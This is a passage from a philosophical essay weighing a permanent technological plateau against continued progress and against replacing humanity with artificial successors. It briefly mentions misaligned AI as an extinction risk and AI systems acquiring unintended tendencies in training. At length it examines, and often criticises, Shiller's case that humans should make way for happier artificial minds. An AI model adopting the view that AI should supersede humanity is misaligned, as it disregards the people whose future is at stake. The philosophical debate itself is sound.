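Even a plateau at today's level may be safer than the Stern Review's figure suggests. According to the EA Forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), humanity is fairly resilient even to shocks that kill most people. Many longtermists, who think our effects on the far future matter a great deal, believe that by far the most likely cause of extinction is misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours. If humanity plateaued and never built such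 an AI, it would avoid that danger.

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks stopping is the dangerous choice. In an article for Works in Progress, he describes an economic model in which a society divides its resources between consumption, which creates risk, and safety, which reduces it. As people get richer, each extra pound of consumption adds less to their happiness, while the life they could lose gets better, so they spend a larger share of their income on protecting it. For example, he says people put much more of life on hold to prevent deaths from Covid than they did in the 1918 pandemic, though the earlier one was arguably deadlier. In his model, growth at first raises the yearly risk of extinction, but the risk then peaks and falls towards zero. Carl Sagan called this period of high risk the "time of perils".

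Some invented numbers illustrate why Aschenbrenner favors faster growth. If slow growth carries a 0.2% risk of extinction every year for 500 years and none after that, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving. If faster growth raises the yearly risk to 0.3% but ends the danger after 250 years, the chance is 47%. For about the first 750 years, a society that stagnates at a yearly risk of 0.1% is more likely than either to still be alive. But its risk never ends, so its chance of survival eventually falls to nearly zero.

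Aschenbrenner acknowledges limits to his model. Safety benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it, so real societies may spend too little on it. The danger may also come from inventing new technologies rather than using them. And if humanity is so fragile that no amount of spending can protect it, growth won't save it. He thinks we should act as if we don't live in that world, because if we do, we are doomed anyway.

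Another problem with applying the model to the plateau is that, in the model, people care more about safety only when they get richer. A society that had deliberately stopped advancing would already have unusual priorities, and it could dismantle its warheads and close its most dangerous laboratories without becoming any richer. Making sure that nobody ever rebuilt them would be harder. Bostrom thinks a world government might be able to block technological change indefinitely with surveillance and mind-altering drugs, but few people would call that a comfortable plateau.

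The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that we are in a time of perils, which he takes to mean fewer than fifty centuries of high risk followed by a risk below 1% a century (Harris 2023, *Summary*). He thinks Aschenbrenner has the best argument for the claim, but he isn't persuaded. The most worrying risks seem to come from technology rather than consumption. The threat of bioterrorism, for example, grows with our ability to make and distribute biological materials. Spending more on safety may not help enough, since a technology for deflecting asteroids would probably have military uses. Settling other planets would do little to protect people from engineered diseases or misaligned AI.

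If Thorstad is right, an advancing humanity probably won't last long enough to fill the universe. titotal, a commenter under Harris's post, gives an example in which humanity faces a 20% risk every century and can expect about four more centuries' worth of value. If a new technology permanently halved the risk to 10%, humanity could expect nine. That is more than double, but far less than a factor of 10¹⁶. Humanity therefore gives up less by stopping when the whole future is more dangerous.

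Another commenter, Wei Dai, asks what could keep the risk at 10% a century forever, since a technologically mature civilisation could build defences against every known threat and wouldn't be surprised by new inventions. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the time of perils in this way, although a third commenter says this is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Wei Dai's point is good, but it also partly supports the case for the plateau, because a society that has stopped inventing things won't be surprised by new inventions either. It would still lack better protection against the weapons and diseases it already knows about.

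Someone who multiplies probabilities by numbers of lives may not need to settle this. If advancing has even a 1% chance of leading to Bostrom's 10³² lives, its expected value is still 10¹⁴ times that of a plateau certain to last a billion years. But by the same method, we should give up that certain future for a one-in-a-trillion chance of filling the universe. Many people would refuse, and Bostrom says there are important unresolved problems about very small probabilities.

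### How good the lives could be

A person can care about how good lives are without caring how many there are. If the population stayed at eight billion, about a hundred million people would die every year. If medicine stopped at today's level, a woman in the year 9000 might still watch her husband forget her name because of dementia. Bostrom expects continued technological and moral progress to overcome some of the disease, poverty, injustice and biological limits that spoil so many lives today.

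In "Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" (2008), Bostrom makes the more ambitious argument that it could be very good for a human being to become posthuman. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity that greatly exceeds what any present human could achieve without new technology. He discusses the capacities to stay healthy and active, to think, and to enjoy life and respond to it with the right emotions. People already value all three. They exercise, they would hate to lose their memory, and they are glad when they can enjoy music that used to bore them. Bostrom supports his claim by asking the reader to imagine these capacities growing gradually.

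A better memory or a longer life doesn't always make someone better off. A man with a perfect memory might never get over an insult, and a woman who lived for a thousand years might tire of everyone she knew. These are reasons to choose changes carefully, and Bostrom doesn't claim that every posthuman life would be good. But the plateau rules out every change, including a cure for dementia. It would be quite a coincidence if human bodies and minds were already at the point where no further change could improve anyone's life.

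Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" (2008) is a fictional letter to a human from their possible future self. The future self urges the reader to extend life, expand the mind and increase well-being, and tries to convey joys that no present human could feel or fully understand. The letter is moving but hard to assess, because the reader has to take these joys on trust. Minds capable of such joy could presumably also suffer in ways we can't imagine.

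The quality argument also supports a much smaller claim than the argument from numbers. If a posthuman life is a hundred times as good as an ordinary one, and the number of people is the same either way, humanity loses 99% of its potential value by ceasing to advance. That is "most of what matters", but it leaves far more than the one part in 10¹⁶ that remains in the argument from numbers. Someone moved only by quality could think that stopping would be a terrible waste and still find it absurd to compare it with everybody dying.

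One can also regret a permanent plateau for reasons that don't depend on total welfare. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees humanity's future as a vast shared project that includes the search for knowledge, the growth of artistic traditions and the hope for a fairer society. A plateau would cut parts of this project short, especially the sciences that depend on new instruments. But people who never built a better telescope could still write new novels and treat one another more justly, so Adams's view gives a weaker reason to reject the plateau than Bostrom's arithmetic does.

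### Whether refusing to build advanced AI would be stagnation

Some longtermists now argue that failing to develop advanced AI would cause permanent stagnation. Settling space, ending ageing and protecting Earth from every kind of disaster may take more science and coordination than humans can manage without help. Without AI, people might live much as they do now for another hundred thousand years, until an asteroid or a supervolcano killed them. A population of eight billion over that period would live less than a billionth of a billionth of the years of life in Bostrom's estimate for biological humans. On this view, a permanent ban on advanced AI would be a catastrophe comparable to extinction, and even a temporary pause would be risky because it might become permanent.

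The weakest step in the argument is the inference that humanity would make no progress without advanced AI. People went from the printing press to the Moon in about five hundred years without it. They might be slower at whatever comes next, but it is hard to be confident that they would fail given a hundred thousand years.

A pause also differs from a plateau, because if humanity eventually fills the universe, starting a little later loses only a tiny fraction of the total. Bostrom calls even a delay of several million years "brief" by this measure. A chapter summary in *Summary thread essays on longtermism chapters* makes the related point that the value of avoiding extinction grows with the length of humanity's future, while the value of merely bringing progress forward does not. So the argument from numbers, which makes stagnation look so terrible, gives hardly any reason to hurry.

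The survival argument is stronger. If humanity faces a 0.1% risk of extinction every year from other causes, a fifty-year pause would carry about a 5% chance that it dies out before it can benefit from AI. The pause would still improve humanity's chances of survival if it lowered the risk that AI kills everyone by more than about five percentage points. People who expect misaligned AI to be the greatest danger will think this quite likely. People alive now have a further reason to want any pause to be short, since they may die before the benefits arrive. Bostrom considers the question from their perspective in a 2026 paper on timing.

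Other people would be glad for humanity to stop advancing. In January 2024, Hayven Frienby asked on the EA Forum why we can't accept the human condition as it existed in 2010. Pointing out how many future lives this would prevent is unlikely to persuade someone who never wanted humanity to fill the universe.

### From advancing to being replaced

All these arguments compare the plateau with a humanity that keeps advancing, so they are much less useful for judging a future without humans. This is easy to miss because Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life rather than *Homo sapiens*. He sees no reason to think that the biological species is what we have reason to value. He thinks it might be very desirable for our descendants to change so much that they were no longer human, and that permanently preventing any such change might itself be an existential catastrophe.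 Artificial minds made by humans would presumably count as Earth-originating too. So a reader who agrees that humanity must survive and fulfil its potential may have agreed to a future with no human beings.

Bostrom warns that another intelligent species that replaced us might lack the qualities we have reason to value. He also counts a world of wealthy, capable machines without consciousness as a flawed realisation, because there would arguably be nobody to benefit from the wealth.

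If the successors flourish, the argument from numbers applies to them most easily. A trillion good lives would be worth as much whether humans or successors lived them, provided that the successors' welfare counts fully and that creating happy beings makes the world better. But the argument doesn't automatically favour replacement, since humans who settled other planets could also have 10¹⁶ times as many lives as humans who stayed at home. If minds in computers can feel, however, Bostrom's largest estimate implies that a universe full of biological people would contain only one life for every 10²⁰ it could have contained. Anyone who condemns the plateau for wasting nearly all of humanity's potential would then have to condemn a galaxy full of thriving human cities for the same reason.

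The survival argument is much harder to apply to replacement. Aschenbrenner compares humanity to a ship on a stormy ocean that should sail quickly to a safe shore before a wave sinks it. The passengers might well agree to hurry, but they would probably change their minds if they learned that the ship would arrive safely with different people on board.

The reader's reason to care about quality of life also depends on whose life it is. "Letter from Utopia" is written in the voice of the reader's own future self, so the reader has an ordinary reason to want the life it describes. If the same letter came from a stranger, whose wonderful life could begin only once the reader's family had died out, the joys would be just as great, but the reader would need a different reason to care about them.

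Another of Bostrom's arguments counts against both a permanent plateau and an irreversible replacement. He thinks we may be badly confused about what is valuable, so we should preserve our ability to find out and to steer the future accordingly. A permanent plateau would prevent people from acting on much of what they learned. An irreversible replacement would leave everything to our successors, who might be wiser than we are or might have stopped caring about the question. A humanity that paused for a few centuries and survived could still choose either future.

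## The case that a humanity that stops advancing can be good enough

Some early economists dreaded the end of growth. Adam Smith assumed that most people would live in pinched conditions wherever wealth stopped growing, and J. R. McCulloch treated high profits as the test of prosperity. John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), accepted that growth must eventually end. He called the resulting condition, in which neither capital nor population increases, the stationary state, and was inclined to think it would be "a very considerable improvement on our present condition".

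Mill disliked a society in which people trample and elbow one another to get ahead. He thought the best state for human nature was one in which nobody is poor and nobody wants to be richer. He believed the most advanced countries needed to share wealth better, perhaps by limiting how much anyone could inherit, and to have fewer children, but no longer needed to produce much more. He saw little attraction in a more crowded world, even a well-fed one, because he thought people need solitude and didn't want every wild meadow ploughed up to feed a larger but no happier population. Someone who accepts the total view would answer that the larger population is still better, provided the extra lives are good.

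Mill thought the stationary state would leave as much room as ever for "moral and social progress", and that people would be more likely to improve the art of living once they stopped worrying about getting rich. But he also expected invention to continue. He doubted that machines had yet lightened anyone's day's work, and hoped that in a stationary society they finally would. Unlike the plateau, then, his stationary state would allow scientists to find a cure for dementia. A defender of the plateau can use his view of wealth and moral progress but not his view of invention.

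People could still do a great deal on the plateau without new inventions. Existing vaccines, bed nets and clean water could save most of the children who now die of measles, malaria or diarrhoea. People could also close factory farms, run better schools, prove theorems and write operas. Some cases are unclear, such as using a familiar method to make a vaccine against a new strain of flu. A very strict plateau would rule that out, but it's hard to see why anyone would want one that strict.

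### Good without being the best

Bostrom and Ord judge a future by comparing it with the best that humanity could achieve, but people rarely judge their own lives that way. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" for taking an option that meets some standard instead of searching for the best one, which often makes sense because searching takes time and effort. Michael Slote, in his Tanner Lectures *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, goes further and denies that rationality requires people to do the best they can for themselves. In one of his examples, someone who has had a good lunch turns down a snack within reach that they would enjoy. They do so because they are fine as they are, not because they are dieting or have something better to do.

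A civilisation that stops advancing might still be good enough. Émile Torres (2020), in *Is existential risk a useless category?*, imagines that after another decade of progress doctors can cure Alzheimer's disease, diabetes and heart disease, and people live to 95 on average. Progress then stops for good, and humanity lives in these conditions for a billion years, with about eight billion people alive at a time. One reader who commented on the paper agreed that this would not be an existential catastrophe, unless humanity had also permanently lost the ability to leave Earth, because then its extinction would be inevitable. But as Hilary Greaves (2023) notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the eventual heat death of the universe makes extinction inevitable in any case. Leaving Earth would only postpone it, though perhaps for a very long time.

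It is harder to say where "good enough" begins. A comfortable Londoner in 1900 could have looked at the parks, trains and concert halls and thought that humanity might as well stop there. If it had, her grandchildren's generation would have kept dying of infections that penicillin cures. People who would stop today may be making the same mistake about dementia. In Torres's example, humanity cures the worst diseases before it stops, which avoids this problem, but the example therefore doesn't defend stopping at today's level.

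Turning down a snack affects only the person who does it, whereas people who stop humanity's progress decide for everyone who comes later. Philosophers have tried to extend satisficing to such choices by saying that an act is permissible if its consequences are good enough. Ben Bradley argues in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006) that every version of this view permits people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose ten patients are recovering well, and eight recoveries would be good enough. On this view, a nurse who switched off two of their drips would do nothing wrong, which is absurd. A government that closes laboratories where scientists would otherwise have found a cure for dementia may be more like the nurse than like the person who turns down a snack.

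Richard Yetter Chappell tried to repair the view by limiting how much effort morality can demand, while requiring people to do as much good as they can with the effort they make. The nurse fails this test, since leaving the drips alone would have been easier and better. Joe Slater, in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, grants that the repair avoids the obvious objections, but he raises a different one. *When Enough Is Not Enough* proposes instead that the good someone does should be large enough in proportion to the burden on them. On either proposal, people could defend stopping only if carrying on would be hard on them, which could well be true of building dangerous technologies but is much less plausible of paying a few thousand people to study dementia.

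Even if satisficing can be defended against these objections, it can't show that the plateau is as good as the alternatives. Someone who says their afternoon is good enough without a snack can agree that it would be better with one. Similarly, a satisficer can call the plateau good enough and still rank an advancing humanity, or the replacement, above it. The satisficer denies that falling short of the better future is a catastrophe, or that people must give up a good future to get a better one. To show that the plateau is equally good, one would have to argue that the alternatives don't actually have the extra value attributed to them.

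### Whether anyone loses out

One argument is that nobody would miss the extra value. When a novelist dies with a book unwritten, its characters aren't disappointed. Nor are the 10³² people who, on Bostrom's estimate, could have lived on other planets. The word "potential" can make this hard to see, because people usually apply it to a particular person. A gifted girl whose parents take her out of school at eleven may feel the loss all her life, but humanity isn't a person who can regret wasted talents.

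Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, cited in Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2024), argues that human extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of people from being born. If she is right, a humanity that stops advancing but stays comfortable seems to avoid most of what makes extinction wrong, because nobody has to die in a war or grow old as one of the last humans alive.

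But a plateau also denies things to people who do exist. A man with dementia who forgets his wife's name in the year 9000 has lost something that a cure would have let him keep. A defender of the plateau has a surprisingly good reply. If humanity had kept advancing, different couples would have met and this man would never have been born, so the people who voted to stop thousands of years earlier haven't made him worse off. Derek Parfit called the general difficulty the non-identity problem.

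This reply covers only decisions made long before his birth. Suppose that when he is thirty his country decides once more not to look for a cure, and that the search would have taken twenty years. He is already alive, and without the cure he may lose his mind to the disease. If each generation chooses the plateau afresh, each will include people like him who are harmed by the choice. Some of them will have voted for it and might not complain, but others will have voted against it or been too young to vote.

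The argument also favours the plateau over the replacement less than it first seems to. If successors who never exist lose nothing, then neither do the humans who are never born because earlier generations had fewer children. Someone who relies on this argument can object to killing people and to leaving the last few lonely, but has no obvious objection to a gentle decline in population that everyone involved accepts.

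### Goods that depend on limits

Nicholas Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) defends limits on enhancement by appealing to the interest we take in human feats. Crowds pay to watch the fastest sprinters, for example, even though any motorcycle could beat them. Agar calls an enhancement radical if it raises important abilities far beyond what is currently possible for humans, which is close to Bostrom's definition of the posthuman. On what Agar calls the objective ideal, the more an enhancement improves an ability, the more valuable it is. On his anthropocentric ideal, a bigger improvement can be worth less to us than a smaller one, because we care about feats we can imagine ourselves attempting. Where we only want a result, such as a picture of a distant galaxy, we can build a telescope instead of enhancing our eyes.

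Michael Sandel's *The Case Against Perfection* (2007) is more concerned with attitudes. He thinks people who want to design their children or themselves fail to appreciate that talents are gifts, in that nobody is wholly responsible for their own. Parents who can't choose their children's traits learn to welcome what they didn't ask for. People are also more willing to share their good fortune when they know it came from luck. They buy insurance together because none of them knows who will fall ill, and Sandel fears that people who had chosen their own advantages would feel less obliged to help the unlucky.

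Neither Agar nor Sandel defends the plateau as a whole. Agar accepts moderate enhancement, and Sandel does not object to healing the sick. Bill McKibben's *Enough* (2003) comes closer. It argues that rich societies should decline some technologies altogether, including inheritable genetic engineering. McKibben, who runs marathons, thought a runner with engineered genes could not learn much about himself by finishing one. In "L'Chaim and Its Limits" (2001), Leon Kass similarly argued that people take life seriously because it is short, and that mortality makes courage and the love of beauty possible. He asked whether professional tennis players would really enjoy playing a quarter more games of tennis.

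If a short life makes people serious, it isn't clear why eighty years should be the right length rather than forty or two hundred. Average life expectancy has more than doubled since 1800, and there is little sign that people love their children less or that courage has disappeared. People also tend to find a purpose in whatever they can't yet change. In 1848 the American obstetrician Charles Meigs resisted anaesthesia in childbirth partly because he thought labour pains were healthy, but few women today would want those pains preserved. Affection for present human limits may come from the same tendency, along with an ordinary preference for things as they are.

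That can't be the whole explanation, though. Taking a bus for 26 miles is faster than running, but nobody regards it as a better marathon. Some goods consist in managing something difficult, and what is difficult depends on one's abilities. But this is also true of other beings. Successors who could run across a continent in a day would lose the human marathon, but they would presumably find some other distance worth training for, one that humans on the plateau would never run. So the argument shows that humans on the plateau would have some goods that their replacements lack, but not that these are better than the goods the replacements would have. It is most useful when someone asks what is good for *us*, given the creatures we are, which is how Agar uses it.

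### Calling the plateau a catastrophe

In a paper first posted in December 2021, Cremer and Kemp object to classing a technological plateau with nuclear annihilation as an existential catastrophe. They trace this classification to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism is the view that acts are right when they maximise total welfare, and strong longtermism is the view that we should sometimes choose whatever we expect to have the best effects in the very long run. They point out that, on this approach, a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that soon wiped out humanity. They doubt that many people would group the two together.

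Their evidence that the approach is unusual is suggestive but thin. In one survey of philosophers, 23.6% were consequentialists, meaning roughly that they judge acts by their outcomes, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90% were men. Neither survey asked ordinary people about a plateau. Cremer and Kemp admit that a view can be rare and still correct. They worry about letting a small, well-funded group choose which dangers to humanity deserve attention when the choice depends on that group's picture of a good future.

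Cremer and Kemp think Bostrom's definition is at least honest, because he says openly that he wants technological maturity. Ord's phrase, "humanity's longterm potential", sounds neutral. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe before holding a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. They reply that nobody can tell whether our potential is safe without some idea of what it is. For example, Ord counts a permanent return to life without farming as a catastrophe, but people who mainly value equality or freedom might not.

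Greaves probably gives the best reply when she says that the concept is evaluative and that there is nothing wrong with that. People discuss existential catastrophes because they would be so bad. On one definition she considers, a catastrophe is an event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, where that value is whatever would be lost if humanity painlessly died out today. The definition leaves open how to measure the loss. Someone who adds up lives will find that a plateau confined to Earth loses nearly all of that value. Someone who cares only about how well people live may find that it loses half, and can use the same definition to conclude that the plateau is a disappointment rather than a catastrophe. Greaves has some sympathy, though, with the complaint that "existential" is an odd word for events that don't end anyone's existence.

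Putting two futures in one category doesn't mean that they are equally bad, as with the two sisters and their lost inheritances, and a commenter on Torres's paper made much the same point. This is fair to Bostrom, but it doesn't fully answer Cremer and Kemp, who also worry about how other people will use the word. They note that journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction. Some longtermists dislike the vocabulary too. The post *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* argues that the field's terms have rules of thumb built into them, and that this draws people away from calculating expected value. Cremer and Kemp, however, think the field relies on such calculations too much.

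Other critics thought the paper was careless about the harms of stopping. In the discussion thread *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a commenter called Rubi complained that it asserted more than it argued, and Cremer replied that she and Kemp were raising open questions and took no position on reversing growth. Someone in the thread responded to the remark that a long future without industry need not be abhorrent to everyone by saying that a future in which 48.6% of children die is abhorrent. That death rate is a strong objection to stopping at a pre-industrial level, but it hardly applies to stopping at a level with modern hospitals.

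Cremer and Kemp propose studying extinction risk separately from the ethics of which futures are good. This modest change would let people who don't want to fill the universe help prevent extinction without first agreeing that the plateau is a disaster. It wouldn't settle whether the plateau is a disaster, and Cremer and Kemp don't try to settle that in their paper.

### Choosing to stop and being made to stop

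Mill hoped that people would be content to stop long before they had to, and the plateau is much easier to defend if they are. But some people will always want to invent things. The post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* describes a popular set of ideas according to which political liberty leads to technological progress. If it does, preventing progress permanently means restricting liberty permanently. Mill also noticed that a country can't safely fall far behind its neighbours. Each country would therefore want to be sure that the others had stopped too.

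Governments can forbid particular technologies without becoming tyrannies. Many countries ban the editing of genes that children would inherit, and a commenter in the *Democratising Risk* thread pointed out that many places forbid their own officials to use facial recognition. A plateau is far more demanding, because it requires every laboratory and amateur inventor to stop advancing technology for as long as humanity lasts. Cremer and Kemp worry that an authoritarian state could gain control of the mass surveillance Bostrom has discussed as a protection against dangerous inventions. Enforcing a plateau would probably require similar surveillance, with the same danger.

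The Amish show that people can turn down a good deal of technology without a police state. Their churches decide which devices to allow, and most of their children choose baptism when they grow up. But they also use hospitals run by outsiders, and anyone who wants a different life can leave for the society around them, which would not be an option if all of humanity stopped advancing.

If people on a plateau were really free to change their minds, they probably would eventually. Suppose each generation lasts thirty years and has a 99% chance of choosing to stay on the plateau. The chance that humanity is still there is about 72% after a thousand years and under 4% after ten thousand. Greaves thinks a world dictatorship would be a catastrophe even if its subjects had about a 1% chance of ever overthrowing it, because what matters is how likely better futures are, not just whether they remain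 possible. By the same standard, an enforced plateau with about a 1% chance of ever ending would lose nearly all of humanity's potential, while a freely chosen one might lose very little if humanity survives long enough to change its mind. It might not, because stagnation isn't perfectly safe once any dangerous technology exists, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth*.

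## The case for replacing humanity with better-off beings

People who find the plateau good enough can still admit that other beings might have much better lives. Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that humans should in that case make way for them. He thought it reasonable to guess that people would be able to build minds at least equal to their own by the end of this century, and he found something selfish in the common fear of what would then happen to humanity. His argument goes roughly like this:

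1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way.
2. They will be able to leave out the traits that make human lives go badly.
3. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
4. The land, energy and materials that now support humans could support artificial creatures with much better lives.
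5. So once people can design such creatures, they should bring about humanity's extinction and leave the resources to them.

Shiller calls the third premise the Future Beneficence Principle and the conclusion the Artificial Replacement Thesis. Bostrom's argument from numbers depends on settling the universe, but Shiller's would work on a single planet.

### Whether the successors would feel anything

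The features Shiller has in mind include consciousness, happiness, friendship, creativity and whatever free will humans have. His artificial creatures could fall in love, write novels full of self-doubt and enjoy a beautiful theorem. He mostly assumes that such creatures are possible, but he sketches an argument in a footnote. Engineers already imitate some of what neurons do. If neurons control everything we do, enough artificial neurons in the right arrangement should produce a creature that behaves as we do. We think animals have feelings when they behave like us as a result of similar mental processes, so it would be hard to deny that the creature has feelings too.

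Behaviour has become worse evidence since he wrote. A language model that has learned from billions of human sentences can describe heartbreak whether or not it has ever felt anything. Some researchers therefore look at how a system works instead. In *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems* (2025), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues work out which features a conscious system should have if each of several scientific theories of consciousness is true, then look for those features in machines. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mental state is conscious when a central "workspace" with limited room makes it available to many specialised parts of the mind at once, so a machine with such a workspace would have one of the indicators. In 2023 many of the same researchers concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but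 they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the indicators.

Their 2023 report rests on the working assumption that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts this in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025). He thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive, and in particular on having a body that must constantly keep itself going. A simulated brain might feel nothing, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. But a simulated calculator really does add, and nobody has shown whether feeling is more like wetness or addition. If Seth is right, people might still make sentient successors out of living material, but these would need something like food, so they would be less likely to manage on far fewer resources than humans use.

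Experts are far from agreeing on whether AI systems will have subjective experience. Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). The median researcher gave a 25% chance that such systems would exist by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100. These are guesses, since nobody knows how to test for subjective experience. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel expects that people will soon build systems that are conscious according to some mainstream theories but not others, without knowing which theories are right. Even if a machine were conscious, it might not be sentient, or it might be sentient and miserable.

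Shiller's first premise is about what people will eventually be able to make, so doubts about present machines don't refute it. Those doubts matter more when deciding whether to act on the premise. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the successors feel anything, and that if they do, their lives are 50% better than ours. With equal numbers, replacing humanity would have only 75% of the expected value of keeping it. But if the same resources could support a hundred successors for every human, even a 2% chance of sentience would make replacement better in expectation. As with the one-in-a-trillion chance of filling the universe, that is a reason to distrust the method. It is also a reason to wait for better evidence, since humans couldn't use that evidence if they were already extinct.

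### Lives without human vices

Shiller supports his second premise by observing that evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. People's joints ache, their minds slow and they die. They also want things they can't have, give in to temptations they later regret, and treat one another cruelly. He sees no reason why other intelligent beings must have these faults. Designers could make creatures who were caring, wise, good-humoured, emotionally stable and permanently healthy.

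*Post humanity as an objective good*, a critique of similar hopes for genetic enhancement, argues that more capable beings are not necessarily happier, partly because some abilities are useful only as an advantage over other people. If everybody in a concert crowd stands on a box, nobody sees any better. This isn't much of a problem for Shiller, whose list is mostly about health and temperament, because a creature can benefit from never getting depressed even if its neighbours never get depressed either.

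It is less clear that anyone would build the creatures Shiller describes. A company that could make either contented minds or hard-working ones might well make the hard-working ones without considering how they felt. Engineers also train current AI systems until they behave as wanted, rather than choosing their traits one at a time, and this can leave the systems with unintended tendencies. Shiller assumes only that developers who try to keep human vices out of their creations will find it comparatively easy. Even if he is right, someone would have to make sure that developers made the effort.

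### From not harming the future to improving it

Few people think it is all right to make small gains for themselves by doing far greater harm to future generations. Shiller calls the rule against this the Future Nonmaleficence Principle. He thinks, for example, that it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for economic gain even though, because of the non-identity problem, this may not make the people who suffer any worse off.

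Shiller then argues that anyone who accepts this principle should also accept the Future Beneficence Principle. The obvious objection is that harming people is worse than failing to help them, but he thinks the distinction between doing and allowing is highly suspect. In his view, it gets much of its appeal from the distinction between what people intend and what they merely foresee, and neither principle mentions intentions.

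Perhaps it matters instead whether we lower people's well-being or merely fail to raise it. Suppose that if a government burns its coal, the people of 2200 will have lives worth 50 each on some scale, and if it leaves the coal in the ground, a different set of people will have lives worth 80. Burning the coal lowers nobody's well-being from 80 to 50, so the objection must be that the government chose the lower level when it could have chosen the higher one. But that objection applies equally to any generation that could have raised the level from 50 to 80 and didn't. We might distinguish the two cases by comparing each choice with the course history was already taking. Shiller replies that there may be no such course when the future depends so heavily on what we choose.

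He also points out that almost every large policy will do both good and harm in the distant future. If only the harm counted, a government could never start a vaccination programme that would protect millions of children but injure a few.

This last argument shows that future benefits must count for something, but not that they must count as much as harms. If each benefit had half the weight of a harm of the same size, the vaccination programme would still pass easily. But giving benefits less weight does little to weaken the case for replacing humanity. The benefits Shiller has in mind could last for as long as the Earth can support anyone, so even at a tenth of their full weight they could outweigh a great deal of harm.

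A more promising way to separate the principles is to say that we must leave future people with good enough lives. Heating the planet is then wrong because it leaves people with floods and failed harvests, whatever would have happened otherwise. A generation that has ordinary human children who live decently does no such wrong, even if happier beings could have replaced it. This view doesn't depend on the distinction between doing and allowing, and it explains the climate case about as well as Shiller does. But it has the same problem as other appeals to "good enough", since it would let us refuse the people of 2200 a cure for dementia that we could provide with almost no sacrifice.

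So there probably is a reason to improve the lives of whoever comes next. But in the climate and dementia cases, there will be a next generation of humans either way, and the choice only affects how well they live. Shiller applies the principle to a choice between having such a generation and having something else. Someone can accept the principle for the first kind of choice and say that the second needs a separate argument, because it raises the question of what humanity's continued existence is worth. Shiller thinks there is no good reason to treat the cases differently, but his comparison with global warming doesn't establish that.

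The fourth premise adds a complication, because artificial creatures that used fewer resources could be more numerous as well as happier. Their greater number would make the future better only if extra good lives add value, as the total view holds. Shiller deliberately doesn't say why we owe anything to future generations. If the reason is only that whoever exists should be as well off as possible, ten billion blissful creatures are no better than one billion.

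### Which children to have

Shiller draws on procreative beneficence, a principle the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed in 2001. It holds that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one with the best expected life. On this view, a couple at a fertility clinic who learn that one embryo carries a painful disease should choose another. Shiller extends the principle to artificial offspring, arguing that if they would have better lives than human children, it is irrelevant that they are made of silicon and don't come out of our bodies. Savulescu has written that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line", as Jon Rueda notes in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity* (2022).

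But the couple at the clinic will have a child of their own whichever embryo they choose. Suppose the doctor also offers them an embryo from two healthier and more cheerful strangers, whose child would probably have a slightly better life than any child of their own. Most people would think the couple could decently refuse. If being related to a child gives parents a reason to prefer it, procreative beneficence doesn't settle the choice between human and artificial children either.

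A defender of Shiller's argument could say that "slightly better" makes this example too easy, and that the couple should hesitate if their own child would live in constant pain. That seems right, but ordinary human lives aren't spent in constant pain. Shiller also gives a reason not to rely on Savulescu's principle alone, which is that replacing humanity would benefit every later generation, not just the next one. The case for it would therefore be much stronger than the case for choosing one child over another.

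### How humanity would end

The word "extinction" makes the proposal sound more violent than it is. Shiller rules out forcing replacement on people and doesn't want anyone to kill themselves. Humans could have artificial children instead of natural ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. If every couple had one child, a population of eight billion would halve each generation and take about a thousand years to disappear. Shiller doesn't think the last people need be lonely, since they would have each other and their artificial offspring for company.

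John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that doing so could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. That could console the last humans, but it would equally be a reason for people to create artificial offspring while still having ordinary children.

Shiller claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". He doesn't claim that people have a duty to do it, and allows that they may do nothing wrong by refusing. He wouldn't bar anyone from having children, since a right to reproductive autonomy may entitle people to decide this for themselves.

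These limits make the proposal much more humane, but they don't follow from his principle. The principle requires us to act when we would lose *comparatively* little, and both a miserable final generation and a massacre would be tiny losses next to a utopia that might last forever. To rule them out, Shiller needs rights that hold even when violating them would do more good. Someone who accepts such rights may wonder whether people have other claims that an enormous benefit to strangers can't override.

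The limits also make extinction unlikely. Suppose 99% of people gladly stop having children, but the remaining 1%, about eighty million, have three children per couple, as do their descendants. Their numbers would grow by half each generation and reach eight billion in roughly 340 years. Without force, humans and artificial beings would probably share the world.

### Keeping imperfect humans around

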